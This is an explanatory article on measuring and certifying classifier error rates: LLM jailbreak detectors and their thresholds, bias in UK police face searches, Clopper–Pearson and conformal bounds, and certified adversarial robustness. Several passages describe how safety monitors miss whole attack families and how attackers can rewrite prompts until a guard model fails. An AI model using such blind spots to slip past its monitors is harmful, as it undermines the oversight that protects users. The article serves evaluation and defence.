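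Chance explains little of this. A threshold set on only 200 prompts could by chance produce a false positive rate of up to about 9%, but most of the combinations exceeded that. The small sample was not the cause either, since MTK had fewer false positives when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording also made little difference.

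The deciding factor was the kind of prompt. MTK and the linear probe gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, which lowered the threshold. Both detectors had other Dolly prompts among their reference examples of harmless text. That may explain part of the effect but not all of it, because the text filter uses no reference examples and also exceeded the false-positive budget. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still imperfectly.

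On Llama-2, the MTK detector's mean detection rate over the twelve attack families was 96.5%, but it also flagged 23.6% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat prompts brought its false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4% and lowered its mean detection rate on Llama-2 to 57.0%.

When harmful messages are rare, an operator can check the false positive rate on its own traffic without labelling anything. Almost all flags are false alarms, so the share of traffic flagged nearly equals the false positive rate. The invented filter would flag 1.009% of traffic, against a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate is much harder to check, because the operator needs messages it already knows to be harmful.

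### How a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

MTK on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of attacks, but with its threshold set on ToxicChat, it detected only one of the 500 prompts (0.2%). On average, an attack prompt outscored 91.8% of harmless prompts, but the false-positive budget put the threshold at a score that only about 5% of harmless prompts exceed. If every attack in a family outscores 92% of harmless prompts but falls below the top 5%, the detector misses them all despite the high AUROC.

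AUROC averages a detector's detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. A detector that catches nothing at false positive rates below 5% can therefore still have an AUROC of up to 0.95, and one that catches nothing below 1% can reach 0.99. An operator who can accept a false positive rate of at most 1% can use only one hundredth of the range that AUROC covers.

The gap does not have to be this large. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would correspond to a detection rate of about 63% at a 5% false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found that several families fell far short of the expected rate because their scores were bunched below the threshold.

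On Llama-2, detection of the same family increased from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator might accept the extra 2.2 points, which would add about 220,000 false alarms on 10 million messages. The measured increase is also imprecise, since it represents only 11 of the 500 harmless test prompts.

AUROC can even favour the wrong detector. These are the means over the twelve families on Llama-3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts:

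| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% budget | Detection rate, 1% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

MTK has the highest AUROC and the highest detection rate at the 5% false-positive budget, but at 1% the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK. The researchers had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to this language model, and they warn against using their results to rank detectors. But no detector's mean detection rate exceeded 41.6% on any of the four models at the 1% budget. On the invented operator's traffic, a detector with those rates would catch 416 of the 1,000 harmful messages and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

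Developers can fix a known gap in detection, but the fix may create others. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference examples with ones resembling the family it had missed. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but mean detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of both the targeted family and the other eleven, which fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who changes the reference examples therefore has to measure detection of every family again.

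Detection also depends on which reference examples are randomly chosen. When the researchers redrew only those examples, MTK's detection of that family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran MTK with about 50 different random seeds, which change the reference examples among other things. The seed in the published software had the highest mean AUROC on three of the four language models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not explain why, but a user who picks a seed at random should expect a somewhat lower score.

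The study did not cover the large guard models that companies sell, which may do better. Its attackers were also easier to catch than some real ones, because they reused published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detector. However, a missed attack prompt does not always lead to harm. The researchers reviewed 40 answers that an automated grader had labelled harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

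### Testing police face searches

The best public record of operators changing a threshold comes from face recognition. UK police can search the Police National Database for the face of an unknown suspect, using a picture from CCTV or a doorbell camera, for example. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests, the database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and police make around 25,000 searches a month. Software from Cognitec returns the most similar photographs as a list of possible matches.

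The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this software and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a test database of about 180,000 real custody photographs. The database was balanced to include about 30,000 photographs for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders.

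In 3,513 searches, the database also held a reference photograph of the volunteer. The detection rate is the share of these searches that returned it. In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the volunteer's photograph out, so any match was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned anyone above the threshold.

With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That near-perfect score leaves out the cost of having no threshold, which is that a search for someone who is not in the database returns a list of strangers. A threshold can prevent this, at the price of missing some people who are there:

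| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The Home Office states that, at the setting police use, the software returns a match in over 99% of searches for someone who is in the database. In the laboratory's results, detection reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so the police setting was probably no stricter than that.

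### Error rates by subgroup

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but the rate varied widely by race, sex and age. It was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 9.9% for women and girls and 0.4% for men and boys. Across all volunteers, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over about 42.

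The rate for white volunteers is so low that its standard error is as large as the rate, which makes the exact ratio between the groups unreliable. But the gap between white volunteers and the other two groups is much too large to be due to chance. The difference between Asian and Black volunteers is not statistically significant.

A match is therefore stronger evidence for some groups than for others. Suppose one search in ten is for a person who is in the database. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.80, 99.6% of the searches that returned a match for a white suspect would have found the right person, compared with 67% for a Black suspect and 53% for a Black woman. An officer who sees only the list of matches cannot see this difference.

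At a stricter threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives for any group, but some inequality remained. The software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers, and these differences are statistically significant. A missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, whereas a false match can cast suspicion on someone with no connection to the crime.

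The overall false positive rate also depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group, the rate was 34% at a threshold of 0.70. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match the ethnicity and gender of people arrested, the rate fell to 13% with the same software and threshold. Black people accounted for about 10% of the arrests in this calculation and 25% of the wrong top matches.

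A content filter's false positive rate is an average over many kinds of harmless input, such as office emails, medical questions and crime fiction, so it changes when their proportions do. An operator whose users write a lot of crime fiction could exceed its limit on false positives without any change in the filter.

### The stricter threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes the chiefs' response using internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a stricter threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

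These percentages count all possible matches, right or wrong, so they do not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, even the 0.90 threshold found 91.9% of the people who were in the database. If it worked as well in the field, at most about 15% of police searches were for someone in the database, since only 14% returned a possible match. Before the change, 56% had returned one. On that assumption, nearly three-quarters of those 56% had returned only the wrong people, and the police lost little by no longer receiving those matches.

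The forces could reply that their pictures are much worse than the laboratory's. The volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a CCTV picture can be blurred or taken from a bad angle. A correct match might score well below 0.90, in which case the stricter threshold would have removed many useful leads. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* suggests that picture quality is a serious problem, though the 2% and the 56% may be based on different ways of counting matches.

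The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so every search has more chances to find a lookalike. At the same threshold, the false positive rate would therefore be higher in the field than in the laboratory. Both explanations are probably partly right. To find out how much each contributed, the police would have had to follow up a sample of the matches that the stricter threshold removed and count how many were correct.

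Outsiders had little chance to raise the question. Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found out more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

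### Human review and the 2026 inspection

The Home Office's main reply is that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before they act. The Home Office describes these checks as long-standing safeguards that reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. According to the documents Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

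This is a reasonable defence in principle, because the harm from a false match depends on what people do with it. But the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, so it did not measure how many false matches the reviewers catch. Their task is also hard, because the software searches millions of photographs for the faces most like the suspect's, and the wrong people on the list therefore tend to be lookalikes.

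In 2026, some evidence emerged that the review does not always work. According to a summary by Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime, a parliamentary briefing from April linked a retrospective search to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January. In November, the police inspectorate for England and Wales published the inspection the Home Office had requested.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from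 ethnic minorities, and that some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, gives figures from the inspection. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, but the figure does not show how many found the right person. Forces did not always record their searches, so precision in the field is hard to work out even afterwards. The inspection therefore shows that human review sometimes failed, but not how often.

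The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. Its companion *Summary* (2025) reports that the National Physical Laboratory found settings at which the new algorithm is highly accurate and has no significant demographic variation. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026, but no results appear to be public, so the evidence for the new algorithm still comes mainly from the laboratory.

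"No significant variation" at one setting is a weaker claim than it may seem. The old software's false positive rates did not differ significantly between groups at a threshold of 0.85 either, where it still found 97.4% of the people in the test database. A test with 401 volunteers can also miss real differences when errors are rare. At that threshold, the old software's false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and girls and 0.0% for white volunteers.

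The new algorithm may well be better, but its fairness in use will depend on which threshold the police choose and keep. The Home Office plans to base its recommended settings partly on the laboratory's evidence and to monitor the service in use. It treats later changes to the national settings as operational policy for the police to decide. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it also announced an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. No such watchdog existed when the police chiefs reversed the stricter threshold in 2024.

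## What a finite test can guarantee about error rates

A developer has good reason to claim a false positive rate of 0.05% instead of 1%, because the lower rate spares an operator most of its false alarms. But any test of that claim uses a finite number of messages, so the result depends partly on luck. The invented filter flagged 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, but it might have flagged 6 or 15 of another 1,000 from the same source. A statistical guarantee, the first of the three meanings of "certified", allows for this variation by giving an upper bound on the true rate instead of the measured rate.

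### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The standard bound for a count of errors is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934. Suppose a classifier makes *E* errors in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate were *u*, the chance of *E* or fewer errors would be

*F*(*E*; *n*, *u*) = Σ<sub>*i*=0…*E*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) *u*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. This chance falls as *u* rises. The upper bound is the value of *u* at which it equals a chosen level *γ*, usually 5%. At any higher error rate, a result this good would be less than 5% likely.

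With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the bound is 1 − *γ*<sup>1/*n*</sup>. For 1,000 error-free trials, that is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup>, or about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 error-free trials (5,990, to be exact). Each error makes the test longer:

| False alarms in the test | 95% upper bound after 1,000 harmless messages | Harmless messages needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
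| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30% | 5,990 |
| 1 | 0.47% | about 9,500 |
| 3 | 0.77% | about 15,500 |
| 10 | 1.69% | about 33,900 |

The last row is the invented filter's result. Its measured error rate was 1.0%, but the test only supports a claim of "at most 1.7%, with 95% confidence". The 95% means that if many testers used this method, no more than 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate.

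A classifier's true error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.05% makes three errors on average in 5,990 trials and has only a 5% chance of making none. To have an 80% chance of making none, it needs a true error rate of about 0.004%, which is about 13 times lower than the limit.

Detection rates are harder to bound because harmful messages are rare. Catching 29 harmful messages without a miss is enough to show a detection rate above 90%, but if 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 290,000 random messages to find 29. Testers usually collect harmful examples from elsewhere, so the bound applies to that collection and not to the operator's traffic.

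The formula also applies only if the trials are independent. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a constructed example with 600 brain recordings from 30 people. A classifier gets 97.0% right when its training data includes other recordings of the same people, and 71.0% when it is tested on new people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30, however many recordings each person supplies. Similarly, a test on 6,000 attack prompts that a program generated from ten templates gives little evidence about the error rate on an eleventh template.

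### Picking the best score

The bound holds for a classifier that the developer chose without looking at the test results. Baygin and colleagues consider a developer who instead scores fifty classifiers on the same 200 test items and picks the best. Each has a true accuracy of 86%, but if their errors are independent, the highest score will average 91.2%. In the worked example, the chosen classifier scores 92.0% on those items and 86.0% on 200 unused ones.

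A score of 92.0% on 200 test examples means 16 errors, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 12% on the error rate. The true error rate is 14%, so the bound is too low, although it was calculated correctly. The 5% risk of a bad bound applies to one classifier, and here the developer had fifty chances to get one.

Reporting only the best of many classifiers can make even a very low error rate look lower than it is. A classifier whose true false positive rate is exactly 0.05% has a 5% chance of making no errors on 5,990 harmless messages. If a developer tests fifty such classifiers and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes no errors is 92%. A developer who reports only that one appears to have shown a rate below 0.05%.

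One remedy is to divide the allowed risk among the candidates, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With fifty candidates, each has to pass at a level of 0.1% instead of 5%, and the number of messages it must classify without error rises from 5,990 to about 13,800. The other remedy is to choose a winner on one dataset and test it once on another. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each one only as a development set after a round of testing.

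Test scores can be less accurate when a developer works adaptively, using earlier scores to build the next model. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the scores of *k* models chosen independently of *n* test items differ from their true values by roughly √(log *k* / *n*) at most. With adaptive choices, the error can grow to about √(*k* / *n*), which for fifty models is between three and four times as large.

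In practice, repeated use of the same test data often does less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants could check their scores repeatedly against the same data. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One reason may be that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing fifty models gives far fewer than fifty independent chances of a misleadingly good score.

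A larger test set also reduces the inflation that comes from picking the best candidate. With 10,000 items instead of 200, the best of the fifty equal candidates would score about 0.8 points too high instead of five. That hardly affects a choice between classifiers at 86% and 92%, but it is far larger than a claimed false positive rate of 0.05%.

### Certifying a threshold

Choosing a threshold raises the same problem, because an operator who tries twenty thresholds on one set of labelled messages and keeps the best is also selecting among candidates. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test, and one version of its method avoids the Bonferroni correction.

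The method suits selective prediction. Here a classifier acts only when its score is high enough and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the message to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it acts. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical filter wants it to block messages automatically, with at most 10% of the blocks wrong.

1. Freeze the classifier. Fix the limit on the error rate, *α* (here 10%), and the acceptable risk of a false certificate, *δ* (here 5%). List the thresholds to test, from the strictest to the most lenient.
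2. Draw fresh labelled messages that played no part in training or in the first step.
3. At the strictest threshold, count the blocks and the wrong blocks, and calculate the upper bound on the error rate at level *δ*.
4. If the bound is within the limit, go on to the next threshold. Stop at the first failure.
5. Use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, there is no certificate.

The results might look like this:

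| Threshold | Blocks | Wrong blocks | Measured error | 95% upper bound | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 179 | 7 | 3.9% | 7.2% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 11.1% | Fail, stop |
| 0.85 | 500 | 36 | 7.2% | 9.4% | Not reached |

The operator uses 0.95, because testing stops at 0.90, where the measured error is below 10% but the bound is not. The operator may not use 0.85, even though it would have passed, because the guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most *δ*. An operator who continues after a failure gets a new chance of a false pass each time.

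The result also depends on the starting threshold. With a limit of 10%, a threshold that produces fewer than 29 blocks fails even if none of them are errors, and the procedure ends there. Operators can use separate data to choose a starting threshold that is strict enough to pass and lenient enough to produce some blocks.

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting *λ* that satisfies

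*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R̂*(*λ*) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *R̂*(*λ*) is the average loss on *n* labelled examples and *B* is the largest possible loss on one example. If the loss is 1 for a missed harmful message and 0 for a caught one, *B* is 1. With 1,000 harmful examples and a limit of 10%, the filter may miss at most 99 of them. The second term allows for the worst case, in which the filter misses the next message too.

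"Conformal Risk Control" describes a way to set a model's threshold that keeps the error rate within a chosen limit on average over repeated calibrations, but a particular calibration may exceed the limit. In one of the paper's experiments, a model marked polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many single runs were over 10%. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the classifier for a year would probably prefer Learn-then-Test, which limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose error rate is over the limit.

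Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Missed harmful messages meet this condition, because lowering the threshold never causes more misses. The share of blocks that are wrong does not meet it, since in the table above it rises from 3.9% to 8.0% and then falls to 7.2% as the threshold drops. Learn-then-Test can handle losses that do not meet this condition.

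Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied the conformal approach to email filters, with a target false positive rate of 1%. They held back 2,000 legitimate emails and flagged a new email only if at most 19 of them scored at least as high. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, a threshold chosen in the ordinary way on validation data gave a false positive rate of 4.0% on the test emails. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but also reduced the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%.

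With 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation data, luck would almost never turn a 1% false positive rate into 4%. Ties are a more likely cause. Claude gave only 11 different scores across all the emails, so moving the threshold by one step adds or removes a large block of messages. When held-back legitimate emails tie with a new email, the conformal rule counts them as if they had scored higher. That makes it less likely to flag the new email, which keeps false positives down but also lowers detection. Detection fell much more for GPT-4o, which gave ten different scores. It went from 88.7% to 56.4%, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject that classifier for a 1% limit. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o produced finer scores and a detection rate of 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

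### When there is too little data for a certificate

A valid certification procedure can fail to certify anything. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tried to certify language models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. At strict risk limits, the simplest bound certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, and the best of three bounds certified 80.

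In many cases the model's error rate was too high. A model that errs on a share *μ* of all inputs has to abstain on at least (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*) of them to meet an error limit of *α* on the inputs it answers. This minimum assumes that every input it declines would have been an error. A model that is wrong 24% of the time has to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a limit of 10%, and on more if its scores do not rank its errors perfectly.

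Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, worked out how much data a certificate takes when the classifier is good enough. They require a precision of 90% on the inputs where the classifier acts, and allow a 5% risk that any certificate is false. Operators often want a separate guarantee for each group, such as each type of harmful content, and the 5% risk then has to cover all the groups together. For each group to have an 80% chance of passing, the test needs this many labelled examples on which the classifier acted:

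| Groups | True error rate | Examples needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Testing fifty groups instead of one multiplies the number of examples needed per group by 2.5. Raising the true error from 5% to 9%, still within the 10% limit, multiplies that number by 30, so the total for all fifty groups rises from 22,500 examples to about 670,000.

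A standard approximation explains the difference. If *r* is the true error rate, the number of examples per group is roughly

*n* ≈ [ ( *z*<sub>1</sub> √(*α*(1 − *α*)) + *z*<sub>2</sub> √(*r*(1 − *r*)) ) / (*α* − *r*) ]²

Here *z*<sub>1</sub> depends on the allowed risk of a false certificate, and *z*<sub>2</sub> depends on the desired chance of passing (*z*<sub>2</sub> is 0.84 for an 80% chance). The formula gives about 180, 490 and 13,600 examples for the three main cases, close to the exact figures. The number of groups affects only *z*<sub>1</sub>, which rises from 1.64 for one group to 3.09 for fifty. The margin, *α* − *r*, is in the denominator of a squared fraction, so cutting it from five points to one multiplies the requirement by 25. Even a single group needs about 5,400 examples at a true error of 9%.

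A group with 179 examples passes if it has at most 11 errors, or 6.1%. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% usually passes, but one with a true error rate of 9% usually doesn't. A larger test moves the pass mark closer to 10% only slowly, because the uncertainty in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. An operator close to the limit may therefore benefit more from improving the classifier, or letting it act on fewer inputs, than from labelling more data.

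The 80% chance of passing also applies to each group separately. With fifty groups, an operator should expect about ten to fail on the first attempt, and has almost no chance of certifying all fifty at once.

Merging groups reduces the number of examples needed, but the certificate then covers only the merged group's average. Priye and colleagues tested merging on requests to a digital assistant, which fell into 18 scenarios. When they forbade merging across scenarios, certified coverage dropped by 17 to 25 percentage points. Allowing those merges keeps the coverage, but the average may mask a high error rate in one group, as the overall false positive rate did in the police face searches.

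The researchers also tested a simple comment moderator whose proposed blocks were right about 89% of the time. At a target of 90% precision, they could certify 97% of its proposed blocks as one group, and 85% when they certified five types of toxic comment separately. The comments came from a pool in which 48% were toxic, so precision on an ordinary forum would be lower. An AI agent that chose software tools was right 83% of the time, but at the same target they could certify only 17% of its actions as one group and 9% as four separate groups. By Kotte's formula, a score that perfectly separated right choices from wrong ones could have allowed the agent to act on up to 92% of requests, so most of the loss came from imperfect scores and limited data.

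### When live traffic differs from the certified data

All these guarantees assume that live inputs come from the same distribution as the certification data. The conformal methods need only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and live examples together would not change their joint probabilities, but distribution shift breaks that too. Bista and colleagues show that if the two distributions of legitimate emails differ by at most *ε* in the probability of any event, the false positive rate can rise to at most *α* + *ε*. Operators rarely know *ε*, but if it were five percentage points, a target of 1% would allow a rate of 6%.

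In one test, a small language model calibrated on Enron's office emails wrongly flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection, twice the target. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another, in 16 cases where the model's overall error was above the limit. The limit did not hold in 14 of them.

Priye and colleagues deliberately varied the shift, using a system that sorts customer requests by intent. Out-of-scope requests, which match none of the system's intents, made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, precision at the old thresholds fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target.

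If only the mix of requests has changed and the operator knows the new mix, reweighting can make the certificate valid again. The researchers resampled the calibration data to match the new mix and chose the thresholds again. Precision rose to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests. Raising the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30% by resampling also means discarding about 84% of the in-scope examples. When the researchers had to estimate the new mix, the system acted on 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

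Reweighting cannot help if the requests look the same but the classifier is now wrong about more of them. The researchers simulated this by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, newly labelled examples brought precision to 91.3%, but coverage fell by about half, to 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed and the system abstained on everything. An operator also has to notice such a shift before relabelling, and the study's monitor detected a milder shift of 2.5% within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

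Attackers shift the input distribution on purpose. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit unsafe output from a language model, with a guard model that checks each claim as the language model writes it. The guarantee assumes that new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts, and an attacker who rewrites a prompt until the guard misses the answer breaks that assumption. Even a guard with a proven miss rate below 0.3% may miss some harmful messages, and an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly. A bound on the error rate for random inputs does not limit how often that happens, so some researchers instead try to prove that no small change to an input can alter the classifier's answer.

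## Certified robust accuracy and what it proves

The second meaning of "certified" concerns inputs that someone alters on purpose. An attacker can usually make an image classifier get a photograph wrong by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that most of the early ones failed against stronger attacks. A proof that no change up to a given size can alter the classifier's answer would also hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

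### Lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy

A perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that a proof has to cover. For images, it usually contains every image within a distance *R* of the original. If brightness values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes them by *δ*<sub>1</sub>, *δ*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the usual distance is the L2 norm:

‖*δ*‖ = √(*δ*<sub>1</sub>² + *δ*<sub>2</sub>² + …)

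A certificate of radius *R* for an input is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every input within distance *R* of it. Certified robust accuracy at radius *R* is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate of at least that radius.

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and would still get right after any allowed change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking this exactly is NP-complete for common neural networks. Exact methods are too slow for large networks, so researchers compute lower and upper bounds instead. *LiST* (2026), which presents a training method for robust networks, gives these bounds as certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

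Suppose a classifier faces 1,000 test images:

| Result | Images |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong before any change | 100 |
| Right, but an attack within the radius succeeds | 200 |
| Right, no known attack succeeds, no certificate | 100 |
| Right, with a certificate | 600 |

Certified robust accuracy is 60%, and accuracy under attack is 70%. The true figure lies between these bounds, but nobody knows exactly where, because an undiscovered attack might work on some of the 100 images in the third row. A better attack could lower the 70%, and a better proof method could raise the 60%. A developer who reports only accuracy under attack is reporting the upper bound, which is the more flattering of the two.

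One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast a network's scores can change. If the scores move by at most *L* (a Lipschitz constant) for each unit of change in the input, and the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin *M*, then no change smaller than *M* / (*L*√2) can alter the answer. A large margin therefore proves nothing unless *L* is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have *L* = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

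### Randomized smoothing

Limiting *L* restricts how developers can build a network. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it only needs the classifier's answers on noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues certify an input as follows:

1. Make a small number of noisy copies (they used 100) by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every value. Run the classifier on each copy and note the most common answer, *A*.
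2. Make a much larger number of new noisy copies (100,000) and count how many the classifier labels *A*.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound *p* on the probability that the classifier answers *A* on a noisy copy. This is a Clopper–Pearson bound, here with 99.9% confidence.
4. If *p* is above one half, certify the answer *A* with the radius *R* = *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*). Otherwise, abstain.

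Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share *p* of a bell curve to lie below it. It is 0 when *p* is one half and about 2.33 when *p* is 99%.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the answer *A*. The measured share is 99%, but the lower bound is about 98.9%. Φ<sup>−1</sup> of that is about 2.29, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15.

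The formula follows from asking how many votes a change could cost. Changing the input by *δ* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Many different classifiers would answer *A* on a share *p* of the original cloud. The one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. The centre of the cloud starts Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) standard deviations from that boundary, and the move brings it ‖*δ*‖/*σ* standard deviations closer. The share of votes for *A* is then

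Φ( Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ* )

This stays above one half as long as ‖*δ*‖ is less than *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*). Every other classifier with the same *p* gives *A* at least as many votes, so the bound holds for the real classifier, however it works. In the example, a change of size 1.0 would leave the centre 0.29 standard deviations on *A*'s side of the worst possible boundary, so *A* would still get about 61% of the votes.

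The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which answers by majority vote. An operator who certifies the smoothed version but runs the original one to save time has no guarantee. But Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds to classify an image by a vote of 100 copies, compared with 110 seconds to certify one. With so few copies, the vote was too close on 12% of images, and the classifier abstained. An attacker could also force abstentions, so the operator has to decide what happens to an input that gets no answer.

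The noise level *σ* limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same answer, the radius is at most about 3.8*σ*, or 1.9 when *σ* is 0.5. More noise raises that limit but makes the images harder to recognize.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified top-1 accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Top-1 accuracy counts only the classifier's first choice among 1,000 classes. The same smoothed classifier got 67% right on unaltered images. The certified figure comes from 500 test images, about 245 of which were certified correct, so its margin of error is roughly 4 points either way.

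A radius of 0.5 is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each value by 0.5 / √150,528, or 0.0013, which is about a third of one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacker could instead change about 16,000 of the values by one full level each, or a single value by 127 levels.

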